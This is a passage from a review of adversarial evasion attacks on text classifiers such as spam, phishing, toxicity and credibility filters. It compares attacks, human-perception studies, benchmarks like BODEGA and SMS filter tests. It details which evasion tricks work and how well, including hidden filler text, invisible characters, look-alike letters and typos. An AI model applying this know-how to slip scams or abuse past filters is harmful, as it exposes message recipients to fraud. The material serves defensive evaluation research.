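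Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench to fill this gap. It has two datasets for each of five security tasks, and later attack papers such as *Q-FAKER* (2025) have used it. The two spam datasets contain only the body of each email, without the subject line or addresses.

Chen and colleagues also designed a deliberately crude attack, ROCKET, based on tricks reported by practitioners and seen in real user data. It first pads the text with words that are common in texts with the label the attacker wants. It then picks a few words at a time and adds random typos and stray spaces to them, checking the label as it goes, until the label flips or the attack reaches its limit. ROCKET needs no scores, synonyms or language model. The table compares it with BERT-Attack, which they also restricted to using only labels. The target was a BERT classifier that was 92% to 99.7% accurate on unaltered texts.

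| Dataset | Average words | ROCKET: success | Queries | BERT-Attack: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: SpamAssassin | 309 | 1.1% | 60 | 2.2% | 4,336 |
| Spam: Enron | 312 | 6.5% | 57 | 1.4% | 2,955 |
| Unreliable news | 499 | 7.2% | 300 | 7.0% | 3,967 |
| Satirical news | 647 | 4.4% | 324 | 30.6% | 5,102 |
| Unverified reviews | 100 | 38.7% | 219 | 43.0% | 1,625 |
| Machine-written reviews | 67 | 97.2% | 37 | 94.6% | 401 |
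| Hateful and offensive tweets | 14 | 72.4% | 19 | 56.8% | 139 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 58 | 64.2% | 79 | 40.4% | 451 |
| Sensitive company email, set 1 | 22 | 84.5% | 21 | 90.3% | 141 |
| Sensitive company email, set 2 | 29 | 82.0% | 53 | 92.4% | 306 |

ROCKET usually matched or came close to BERT-Attack using a small fraction of the queries. But almost no attacks worked on spam, the task closest to a mail filter's. TextFooler succeeded on 0.2% of SpamAssassin emails and 0.1% of Enron emails. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of scores and the distinctive features of these datasets. Length may matter as much, since a few typos change a much larger share of a tweet than of a long email. ROCKET succeeded at most 7.2% of the time on the four datasets that average 300 words or more, and at least 38.7% of the time on the other six.

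The second-priority measures show that ROCKET's changes are conspicuous. It added the word "peace" 180 times to each tweet. The average edit distance was 1,083, nearly all from this padding, compared with 11 for TextFooler, and a grammar checker found 45 more errors per text. Yet perplexity fell by 98%, which would normally mean that the altered tweets were far more fluent. Chen and colleagues suspect that language models have learned from a lot of informal text that resembles ROCKET's output, but the repetition is a more likely cause. If a 14-word tweet has a perplexity of 500 and the model gives each repeated "peace" a probability close to 1, the perplexity over all 194 words is about exp(14 × ln 500 / 194), or 1.6. A limit on perplexity would therefore not have excluded the most conspicuous texts in the test.

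To check whether the meaning survived, three people rated 100 altered texts per attack for each task, on a scale from 0 (no harmful meaning left) to 2 (fully preserved). On toxic text, ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. Many of the texts that the more sophisticated attacks got past the filter had therefore lost the content it was meant to catch. On fake reviews, the scores were close, with 1.78 for ROCKET and 1.71 for TextFooler. The raters didn't assess spam.

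Chen and colleagues also tested a defense that replaces rare words with more common ones. On the tweets, it restored the original label for 85% of TextFooler's altered texts but only 13% of ROCKET's. This comparison favors ROCKET because the defense was built for word substitutions. Spelling correction and a rule against excessive repetition would be more obvious defenses against ROCKET.

Five messages that Chen and colleagues collected from Chinese social media fit the argument best. Three disguise words by changing, deleting or inserting characters, and the other two add irrelevant material. One advertises a website with scandalous photographs of a celebrity and ends with a phrase about swollen gums. That phrase won't deter someone looking for such photographs. Similarly, a person who posts an insult doesn't need the victim's trust.

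The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally. They want researchers to give natural wording lower priority only when it conflicts with getting past the filter, keeping the meaning or using fewer queries.

### Messages that have to convince someone

That conflict is harder to avoid in phishing. A fake bank email fails if the recipient doesn't believe it, and security training tells people to look for errors. Tonni and colleagues make this argument in reply to Chen and colleagues in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. They also give the example of fake product reviews, which readers will dismiss if a computer has obviously altered them.

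Two studies measured how readers react to altered text. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 adults judged texts of up to 50 words that had been altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews in random order, without knowing which was which. They labelled each one positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered reviews with the originals and rated how well the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4.

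| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers judged it computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
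| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

According to the paper's introduction, participants would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, because participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Excluding that share would still remove many of the attacks' apparent successes. For BAE and CLARE, participants' labels were barely better than guesses.

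The two genetic attacks perform best on labels and suspicion together, but the comparison isn't quite fair. They could change at most 20% of a text's words, while the study included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed. Readers found texts with more changed words more suspicious, less clear and further from the original in meaning.

The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave a text its original label, or on the share of changed words they could pick out. The first result is plausible for reviews, where a single adjective may express the whole opinion, so which words are changed matters more than how many. Changing few words mainly helps a sender avoid alarming the reader.

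Readers were much more suspicious of altered texts they found unclear. They judged 86.8% of those they found least clear to be computer-altered, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. The paper also reports that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors, which would contradict the usual advice about phishing.

The researchers may have counted "yes" answers to their grammar question as errors. The question asked whether the text "respects" the rules of grammar, so "yes" means no errors. The attacks with the highest error rates on this question had the lowest rates when readers compared each text with its original (the correlation across the nine attacks is about −0.91). Reported errors also became rarer as attacks changed more words, while an automatic checker found that errors became more common. If the answers were reversed, readers suspected 73%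 of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 45% of those they thought correct, which would support the advice.

Tonni and colleagues collected ratings of 3,015 film-review sentences on a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

| Text | Mean suspicion |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
| Altered, all four attacks | 2.42 |
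| Alzantot's genetic attack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Pruthi's misspellings | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

On average, readers thought even the altered sentences were probably human. They gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. Tonni and colleagues note that if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the overall share rises to 69%, close to the 60% in the other survey. But by that rule 61% of the originals are suspicious too, compared with 21% in the other survey. The gap between altered and original text is about 10 percentage points under either rule, compared with 39 in the other survey. One reason may be that the other survey deliberately included many heavily altered texts.

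The usual measures of overlap with the original barely predicted how suspicious readers found an altered text. Suspicion had a correlation of −0.06 with BLEU, −0.09 with BERTScore and −0.14 with BLEURT, a trained measure. Even that last correlation, the strongest, explains only about 2% of the variation. Readers didn't see the originals, so they could judge only the altered sentence itself. The attacks' own limits also kept most texts close to their originals, and a measure that hardly varies can't predict much. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion therefore has to target it directly. When Tonni and colleagues added a limit on predicted suspicion to TextFooler, readers preferred the new version in 18 of 23 pairs.

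### How far the review studies apply to scams

Both studies used reviews rather than scam messages, and both told readers in advance that a computer had altered some of the texts. People opening an email get no such warning. Tonni and colleagues also ran a second, smaller survey in which they told readers that altered sentences outnumbered real ones. Mean suspicion of the real sentences rose from 2.05 in the main survey to 2.42, the same score that altered sentences had received in the main survey. The score for altered sentences rose less, to 2.64. The effect of the stronger warning suggests that people reading ordinary mail would notice fewer alterations than the participants did.

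Other differences could have the opposite effect. Film reviews are informal, so readers expect odd phrases in them, but a clumsy sentence in a message from a bank stands out. The judgment also differs, because recipients consider whether the sender is genuine and the request makes sense, not whether software has swapped a word. Someone may notice a typo and still click, or distrust a flawless email because it asks for a password.

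Some fraudsters may benefit from looking implausible. Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued in 2012 that an absurd opening email saves a fraudster work because only the most gullible recipients reply. This applies to frauds that need a long correspondence with each victim, but a phisher who only needs a password has little reason to discourage anyone.

The findings about meaning may also be too pessimistic for security tasks. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attacks against sentiment and abuse classifiers and collected 1.5 million altered texts that had changed the classifier's label. For the abuse tasks, they attacked only abusive texts. Five workers then rated each of 5,581 altered texts. The workers still rated about 81% of the abusive texts as abusive, but gave only about 51% of the sentiment texts their original label.

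An attack on a sentiment classifier often changes the word that carries the opinion. In one of *TCAB*'s examples, "the acting is amateurish" became "the acting is enthusiastic", which fooled the classifier by making the review positive. An abusive message more often stays abusive after losing one word. Spam is probably more like abuse, because an offer or a request usually runs through the whole message, but Asthana and colleagues didn't test this.

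Software may still detect an altered text that readers accept. Asthana and colleagues trained a detector to recognize altered texts, and it was right 91.7% of the time on average. It also correctly identified the attack 66.7% of the time. The researchers expect many attackers to use whatever public tool is most convenient, which would make this kind of detection useful. It would help less against a sender who writes their own tool or edits messages by hand.

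### What real campaigns do

Reports from security companies describe simpler methods than most published attacks use. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported in January 2025 that emails with hidden filler text had become more common in the second half of 2024. The formatting hides this text from the recipient, but a filter that reads the email's underlying code still processes it. The invisible characters that Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported in phishing emails in 2026 exploit the same difference between what software reads and what people see.

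Hidden filler can meet all three of a sender's requirements without being a small change. If a sender adds 200 hidden words to a 40-word email, the visible message is only a sixth of the text, and any measure of overlap will show a large difference. The recipient still sees the original wording and link. A study that limited changes to 20% of the words would exclude this attack. A filter can counter it by classifying only the visible text and treating a large amount of hidden text as suspicious in itself.

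Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. They based this on case studies that included phishing websites built to evade a commercial detector. They also thought attackers' reliance on simple tactics explained why security teams had given little priority to defenses against the algorithmic attacks in research papers. Chen and colleagues cite similar findings about images that promote illicit content online.

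In 2022, Chen and colleagues considered paraphrasing attacks unlikely in practice because such attacks needed a special model. The phishing kit that Udinmwen later described uses chatbots to rewrite messages, so paraphrasing no longer takes expertise.

Such reports can't show how common each method is, because security teams probably undercount fluent rewriting. Hidden text and strange characters leave traces that an analyst can find, while a fluently rewritten email looks like any other new email.

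### Training on unrealistic examples

A defender training a filter on altered messages has to decide how realistic those messages need to be. Realistic examples are usually harder to produce, so Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic ones could replace them. For text, they used DeepWordBug's misspellings as the unrealistic examples and the synonym swaps of TextFooler and PWWS as the realistic attacks to defend against. They trained a DistilBERT classifier for one round on ordinary text and four on altered text. The table shows its accuracy under attack.

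| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

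Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on TextFooler's texts, and the difference remained after up to 20 rounds. Training on TextFooler's texts also improved accuracy against PWWS, which chooses synonyms differently. The best classifier was still wrong on more than half of the attacked texts.

This is a test of realism only if synonym swaps are more realistic than misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues call synonym swaps realistic because they are supposed to meet all four of Morris and colleagues' constraints, although Morris and colleagues' own ratings showed that TextFooler's texts often don't. Their other evidence is that a proofreading tool repaired 87.4% of the successful misspellings but only 7.3% of TextFooler's texts. Chen and colleagues, however, would call misspellings realistic because people use them on social media. A safer conclusion is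 that training on misspellings transfers poorly to synonym swaps. A filter whose attackers misspell words might still need training on misspellings, even though Dyrmishi and colleagues call them unrealistic.

Results differ in other areas of security. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained detectors of botnet traffic, the network activity of hijacked computers. They generated the unrealistic examples with a general-purpose method that shifts each number in the direction that most misleads the classifier. None of the examples obeyed the rules of real traffic, such as that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Yet training on them raised accuracy against a realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% on the three datasets to 100% on all three. Unrealistic examples helped detectors of malicious programs little or not at all.

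To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the altered examples lie relative to the originals. They looked at the direction of each change and at how far it goes, which they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = (distance from the original to the altered example) / (distance from the original to the nearest ordinary example that the classifier correctly gives the target label)

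In the botnet data, realistic and unrealistic attacks moved examples in almost the same direction, with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.97. For malware, the directions differed and the unrealistic changes were much less aggressive. The results for text fell in between. DeepWordBug and TextFooler moved reviews in similar directions and about equally far, but TextFooler's texts were more spread out, so training on DeepWordBug's misspellings left parts of the danger area uncovered. The evidence for this spread is weaker than it looks because the measure adds up distances from the center instead of averaging them, so an attack that succeeds on more texts gets a higher total even if its texts are no more spread out.

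On this account, an unrealistic example is useful if it moves the classifier's input in much the same way as a real attack would. That could also explain why shifted vectors worked nearly as well as real paraphrases in training CAD, the detector of planted instructions. A defender can check this by training on unrealistic examples and testing against the attack they expect. For text, unrealistic examples save little time. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example, and the more realistic TextFooler took 0.7 seconds. For malware, the unrealistic method took 0.002 seconds and the realistic one took 45 seconds.

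## How the success of an evasion attack is measured

An attack's success rate depends on which messages the researchers attacked, which altered texts they accepted and how long they let the attack search. Studies make these choices differently, so an 80% success rate can indicate a serious weakness in one study and a minor one in another.

### Rates and their denominators

Suppose a filter catches 950 of 1,000 malicious messages, and an attack gets 760 of those 950 through. Each successful search takes 100 queries, and each failed search uses the full budget of 500 queries. Readers recognize 72% of the successful texts as the same message as the original.

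| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate before the attack | Messages caught / all malicious messages | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| Attack success rate | Caught messages that the attack gets through / messages caught before the attack | 760 / 950 = 80% |
| Detection rate under attack | Messages still caught / all malicious messages | 190 / 1,000 = 19% |
| Mean perturbation rate or similarity | Sum over the successful texts / number of successes | Sum / 760 |
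| Queries per success | All queries, including those of failed searches / number of successes | 171,000 / 760 = 225 |
| Valid success rate | Successes that readers still recognize / messages caught before the attack | 547 / 950 = 58% |
| Smallest perturbation found | No division, one value for each message | For example, 2 words for one message and 9 for another |

The first three rates are linked, because 95% × (1 − 80%) = 19%. The same success rate lowers detection by less when the filter is poor. Here, an 80% success rate lowers detection by 76 percentage points, but it would lower it by only 24 if the filter had originally caught 30% of malicious messages.

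The success rate also depends on the denominator. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) uses a misclassification rate, the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong. In the example, that rate would be 81% of all 1,000 messages, including the 50 that the filter missed without any attack. The average number of queries depends on the denominator too. It is 100 over the successes and 180 over all the attacked messages, but an attacker makes 225 queries for each message that gets through, including the queries used in failed attacks.

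The valid success rate is usually an estimate, because people can check only a sample. If readers judged 100 of the 760 texts and recognized 72, the true share could plausibly be between 63% and 81%, which puts the valid success rate between about 51% and 65%. The rate also describes only what this attack achieved, since a longer search might have found recognizable versions of the 213 messages this one spoiled.

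### What averages over successes hide

Average similarity is calculated only over the messages that get through, so an attack can score lower even as it succeeds more often. Suppose an attack with a strict limit gets 300 messages through with an average similarity of 0.95. The researchers loosen the limit, and another 460 messages get through with an average of 0.80. The overall average falls to 0.86, although the first 300 texts haven't changed. A weak attack can score high because it succeeds only on the messages that need little change.

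Przybyła and colleagues compared their rewriting attack, TREPAT, with BeamAttack, which replaces or deletes words. On factual claims, with 50 queries per text, BeamAttack succeeded on 10% of the texts and TREPAT on 44%. The successful texts had an average similarity in meaning of 0.90 for BeamAttack and 0.82 for TREPAT, but these averages cover different sets of texts. Comparing similarity only on the texts where both attacks succeeded would have been fairer.

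An attack can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, Vitorino and colleagues report these results:

| Attack | Texts misclassified | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 100% | 3.1 | 135 |
| Typos | 50% | 1.6 | 381 |
| Replacements from a short fixed list | 40% | 1.1 | 2 |

An attacker with many messages and few queries might prefer the third attack, which has the lowest success rate. The figures are rough, though. Every misclassification rate in the paper is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the researchers attacked very few texts.

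### Detection rate against permitted distance

A defender needs to know how much a sender must change a message to get it past the filter. Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which shows the detection rate at each limit on change. To draw it, a researcher records the size, or distance, of the smallest successful change found for each message. The detection rate at distance d is the share of messages whose recorded distance is larger than d. Messages that the filter already misses have a distance of 0, and messages for which the attack finds no successful change count as detected at every distance tested.

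The table gives invented curves for two filters, both set to flag 0.1% of legitimate messages.

| Words the attacker may change | Filter A detects | Filter B detects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Up to 5% | 70% | 82% |
| Up to 10% | 45% | 70% |
| Up to 20% | 19% | 40% |

Filter A is better on unaltered messages and worse at every other limit. If changing more than 10% of the words usually ruins a message, the last row matters little, and the defender should compare 45% with 70%.

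Filters have to be compared at the same false positive rate, so a retrained filter needs a new threshold before a researcher compares it with the old one. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) compares detectors of AI-written text at a false positive rate of 1%. On one dataset, the detection rates ran from 41% to almost 100%. Because the false positive rate was the same, this gap can't come from some detectors simply flagging more text of every kind.

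In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured such curves for accuracy, although not at a fixed false positive rate. For each of 1,000 texts, they generated at least 100 altered versions at each degree of change. They then calculated an average score, which is the share of versions that the classifier labels correctly, and a worst-case score, which is the share of texts for which it labels every version correctly. The table shows the results for typos in film-review sentences. "Unguided" typos follow fixed rules, while "guided" typos change the words that most affect the classifier's score.

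| Degree of change | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, average | 95.3% | 90.1% | 84.5% | 73.5% | 54.4% |
| Unguided, worst case | 95.3% | 35.5% | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Guided, average | 95.3% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 54.6% | 48.0% |
| Guided, worst case | 95.3% | 66.3% | 45.0% | 29.7% | 5.8% |

At a degree of 0.05, an unguided typo seldom fools the classifier, but for most texts, a sender who can try 100 versions will find one that does. The success rate also varies widely between texts around the average. If every version of every text had the same 10% chance of fooling the classifier, almost every text would fool it at least once in 100 tries, but 35.5% of texts never did.

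Guided typos lowered accuracy more on average but less in the worst case. Chen and colleagues think this is because the guided attack changes only a few important words and so has fewer versions to try. An evaluation that used only the guided attack would have overestimated the classifier's worst-case accuracy at 0.05 by 31 percentage points. Any accuracy curve drawn from attacks can be too high in this way, because a better search can only lower the curve.

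Chen and colleagues also combine each curve into one number. Starting with the heaviest change, they update a running score V at each step:

new V = β × old V + (1 − β) × accuracy at the next lighter degree

With β set to 0.5, the lightest change gets half the weight. They emphasized light changes because human ratings showed that heavily altered texts are more often invalid, while filters based on sentence similarity, grammar or perplexity didn't track validity consistently. Under the formula, a smaller β gives heavily altered texts less weight, although they write that it gives them more. The combined worst-case score for unguided typos is 21.4, which doesn't show the fall from 35.5% to 2.1%. The full curve is more useful to a defender who knows how much change their attackers can make.

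### How attackable each message is

Raina and Gales use the smallest perturbation to measure the "attackability" of a single text:

attackability distance of x = smallest G(x, x′) over all permitted x′ that the classifier gets wrong

G is the attack's own measure of the distance between the original text and the altered one. For TextFooler, a text counts as attackable if G is below 0.15, robust if G is above 0.35, and neither in between. A spammer with many drafts can send only the attackable ones, so a filter may still let a lot of spam through even if the average G is high.

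Finding the distance for every text takes many attacks, so Raina and Gales trained a small network to use three classifiers' internal representations of a text to predict whether it is attackable. They tested the network on new texts and a fourth classifier it had not seen. It identified texts that were attackable on all four classifiers with an F1 score of 0.28 for film reviews and 0.44 for tweets. Choosing the texts the classifiers were least confident about scored only 0.11 and 0.30.

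The network lost this advantage when they replaced TextFooler with BAE, probably because the texts that are easiest to alter differ greatly between the two attacks. Raina and Gales also ran four attacks with their default limits on film reviews. Depending on the classifier, each attack alone succeeded on 61% to 85% of the texts the classifier had labelled correctly, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. A text that resists one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to another. A small group of texts does seem harder to alter, because if the four attacks on BERT had failed independently of one another, at least one would have succeeded on 99.7% of texts, but the actual figure was 96.1%.

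### The BODEGA benchmark

BODEGA is a public benchmark for attacks on classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built it from four existing datasets and set aside about 400 texts from each for attacks.

| Task | What the classifier reads | What counts as non-credible |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | A whole article | The article comes from a strongly partisan source |
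| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | The sentence uses any of 14 propaganda techniques |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim |
| Rumors | A Twitter post with its replies | The thread starts with a rumor |

The benchmark has no minimum similarity, because Przybyła and colleagues saw no principled way to choose one for each task. Instead, similarity is part of the score:

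BODEGA score = label change × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

An attack can be scored by multiplying label change, similarity of meaning and similarity of characters. Label change is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. BLEURT measures similarity of meaning, and similarity of characters is 1 minus the normalized edit distance. A successful attack with similarities of 0.80 and 0.95 scores 0.76, and a failed attack scores 0. If 80% of attacks succeed with these similarities, the average score is 0.61 over all attacks and 0.76 over successes alone.

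Because the BODEGA score is a product, it favors attacks that do reasonably well on all three factors, but very different attacks can get similar scores. In one test on partisan news, an attack with look-alike characters scored 0.36 and BERT-Attack scored 0.38. The look-alike attack changed the label less often (41% of the time, against 67%) but preserved the meaning better (0.88, against 0.60). The score is also easy to mistake for a success rate. Przybyła and colleagues write that DeepWordBug works on 25% of news articles, but 0.25 is its BODEGA score, and their table lists its success rate as 33%.

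Both similarity measures can miss a small edit that changes a text's meaning. One high-scoring attack changed the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to say 1987, making a true claim false. For one combination of attack and classifier, the researchers examined the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of the four tasks. In 14 of these 80 texts, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

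#### Results from 2024 and 2025

A competition in 2024 showed how much the score can differ from human judgment. The competition, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024), added a fifth task, misinformation about COVID-19, and six teams submitted attacks. Judges rated 100 texts from each team that had fooled an adversarially trained classifier on the fact-checking task. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

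| Team and main changes | BODEGA score | Success rate | Meaning kept | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners, replaced and deleted words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact, replaced words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz, look-alikes and split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri, replaced words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP, look-alikes and replaced words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
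| SINAI, look-alikes | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two attacks with the best scores had the lowest valid success rates. Fact checking is an extreme case, since changing one name or year can change the whole claim. Word replacements would probably do better on long articles. The judges also weren't entirely independent, because one of the first two judges for each text came from a competing team. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between 7% and 65%. However, a filter that cleans its input would stop many of the look-alikes.

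The TextTrojaners attack was a version of BeamAttack. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. They report a success rate of over 99% in the abstract, but the 15 rates in their results table average 97%, and the lowest is 80%, for attacks on the BERT rumor classifier. The attack's BODEGA scores average 0.71, compared with 0.75 for OpenFact. They attribute the changes of meaning to the language model, which suggests words that fit the sentence but may contradict the original word. They suspect that deleted words caused many of the texts that judges found nonsensical.

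BODEGA records the number of queries but doesn't limit it. On the rumor task, TextTrojaners used more than 15,000 queries per text against the classifier with adversarial training. Fazla and colleagues report that BeamAttack, with no query limit, scored 0.79 against BERT on fact checking and 0.84 on partisan news. When Przybyła and colleagues allowed it only 50 queries and narrowed its search settings to suit, it scored 0.09 and 0.

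In the original BODEGA tests, larger classifiers were more accurate but not reliably harder to fool. On fact checking, a classifier built on the 7-billion-parameter model Gemma had an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for BERT, but the best attack on the Gemma classifier scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT.

### False signs of robustness

A filter can seem robust because its scores confuse the attack's search. Many classifiers calculate a raw score for each label and convert these scores into probabilities. With two labels,

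probability of "spam" = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the raw score for "spam" minus the raw score for "not spam", and T is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. If a change of wording lowers g from 3.0 to 2.5, the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.924, and a score-based attack can tell that the change helped. With a T of 0.05, both probabilities are so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The attack sees no difference and has to guess. The label still changes at the same point, where g reaches 0, so the filter is no harder to fool.

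Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on a film review classifier. They also found that a training step that normalizes the gradient can accidentally produce the same extreme confidence, including in DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method. To recalibrate a classifier, they chose the temperature that best matched its probabilities to the correct labels of ordinary reviews. They then attacked the recalibrated copy and gave the resulting texts to the original classifier.

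| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Same classifier, made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with normalized gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The apparent gains almost entirely disappeared. Classifiers with very low confidence cause a similar problem, and recalibrating them on ordinary text doesn't always fix it. For one such classifier, Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage. At that temperature, accuracy under DeepWordBug fell from 32.2% to 22.0%.

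One recommendation is to recalibrate the classifier in every test of robustness. This requires its raw scores, which the owner of a filter has but an outsider usually doesn't. A hard-label attack would be another useful check, because it uses only the predicted label, which changing the temperature never affects.

Raina and colleagues also found a smaller but real improvement. Training with a temperature of 200 moves the classifier's raw scores for different labels further apart. Combined with normalized gradients, this training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after recalibration, and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one percentage point.

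*Tests with familiar attacks.* A defense may work only against the attack it was designed to stop. The organizers of the 2024 competition trained their third classifier on texts altered by BERT-Attack. On propaganda, BERT-Attack succeeded on 32% of texts against this classifier and 70% against an ordinary BERT classifier. The newer attacks OpenFact and TextTrojaners still succeeded against the trained classifier on 93% and 97% of texts, which shows that the apparent protection was narrow. The comparison with BERT is imperfect because the trained classifier used a different model, RoBERTa. On fact checking, even BERT-Attack did about as well against the trained classifier (79%) as against BERT (77%).

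Raina and colleagues saw a similar pattern after adversarial training with DeepWordBug's misspellings. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler. A defender needs to run a new search against the retrained classifier, as these tests did, and also try attacks that were not used in training.

A success rate can also mislead by counting harmless texts that the classifier flags, as in the earlier tests on phishing, spam and fake news. BODEGA avoids this with a targeted setting that attacks only non-credible texts the classifier originally caught.

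The score in the targeted setting can be higher or lower than the score over all texts. For rumors, the best attack on BERT scored 0.20 over all texts and 0.39 in the targeted setting, so the overall score understated the danger. For partisan news, the best score against the largest Gemma classifier fell from 0.45 over all texts to 0.31 in the targeted setting. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors of AI-written text, avoids the problem by altering only the machine-written texts, which leaves the false positive rate on human-written texts unchanged.

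## Tests on SMS and email filters

The few studies that attack spam and phishing filters usually run the filter on the researchers' own computer. Salman and colleagues also sent altered text messages from one phone to another and recorded how the spam-filtering apps on the receiving phone handled them.

Their dataset has 67,010 text messages from 2012 to 2024, 39% of them spam. They set aside 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages for testing and chose 300 of the spam messages to alter. They tested three phone apps, three online services, seven classifiers of their own, and publicly available models. Only 11 of the 33 public models they downloaded would run, and they attacked the seven that were more than 80% accurate.

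### What the attacker could change

Six of the changes are visible to a reader. Five are much like TextBugger's, including the replacement of a whole word, and the sixth inserts a letter. Three rules keep the message close to the original:

- Only the 500 words most common in spam may change.
- Each of these keywords may change by one character at most.
- Links, email addresses and phone numbers stay as they are.

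Replacing a whole word breaks the second rule. The paper's formula for that rule also allows only one changed word per message, so it isn't clear how many words the researchers altered.

The other three changes are the invisible characters, look-alike letters and reordering that Boucher and colleagues introduced. Salman and colleagues state no limit on how many characters these may affect, so their results for visible and imperceptible changes don't compare equal amounts of change. They also don't say whether the rule about links applied to these three changes, although a look-alike letter in a link would break the link.

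An imperceptible change helps a spammer only if the phone and the network don't strip it out. The researchers tested this by sending ten messages with each kind of change to an Android phone and an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and over RCS, a newer internet-based standard. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact and displayed correctly on both phones. Reordering failed because the sending app corrupted the control character before the message left the phone, so this failure doesn't show that networks would block it. The test used one SIM card in one country, and other operators may clean messages differently.

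### Detection before and after the changes

The table shows the share of the chosen spam messages that each group of filters detected. The word-count classifiers are three of the researchers' own models, which use only the words in a message, not their order. The table omits reordering because the paper's app results for it presumably come from damaged messages.

| Change | Three phone apps | Seven published models | Researchers' BERT | Three word-count classifiers |
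|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79–90% | 78–100% | 99% | 62–77% |
| Space inside a word | 47–55% | 51–81% | 94% | 10–13% |
| Inserted letter | 63–68% | 57–89% | 97% | 9–17% |
| Deleted letter | 58–60% | 71–95% | 95% | 9–13% |
| Swapped letters | 63–70% | 56–80% | 96% | 10–18% |
| Similar digit or symbol | 66–70% | 59–87% | 96% | 9–16% |
| Replaced word | 69–73% | 52–85% | 97% | 10–14% |
| Invisible characters | 43–46% | 18–91% | 95% | 7–13% |
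| Look-alike letters | 40–43% | 18–71% | 41% | 7–13% |

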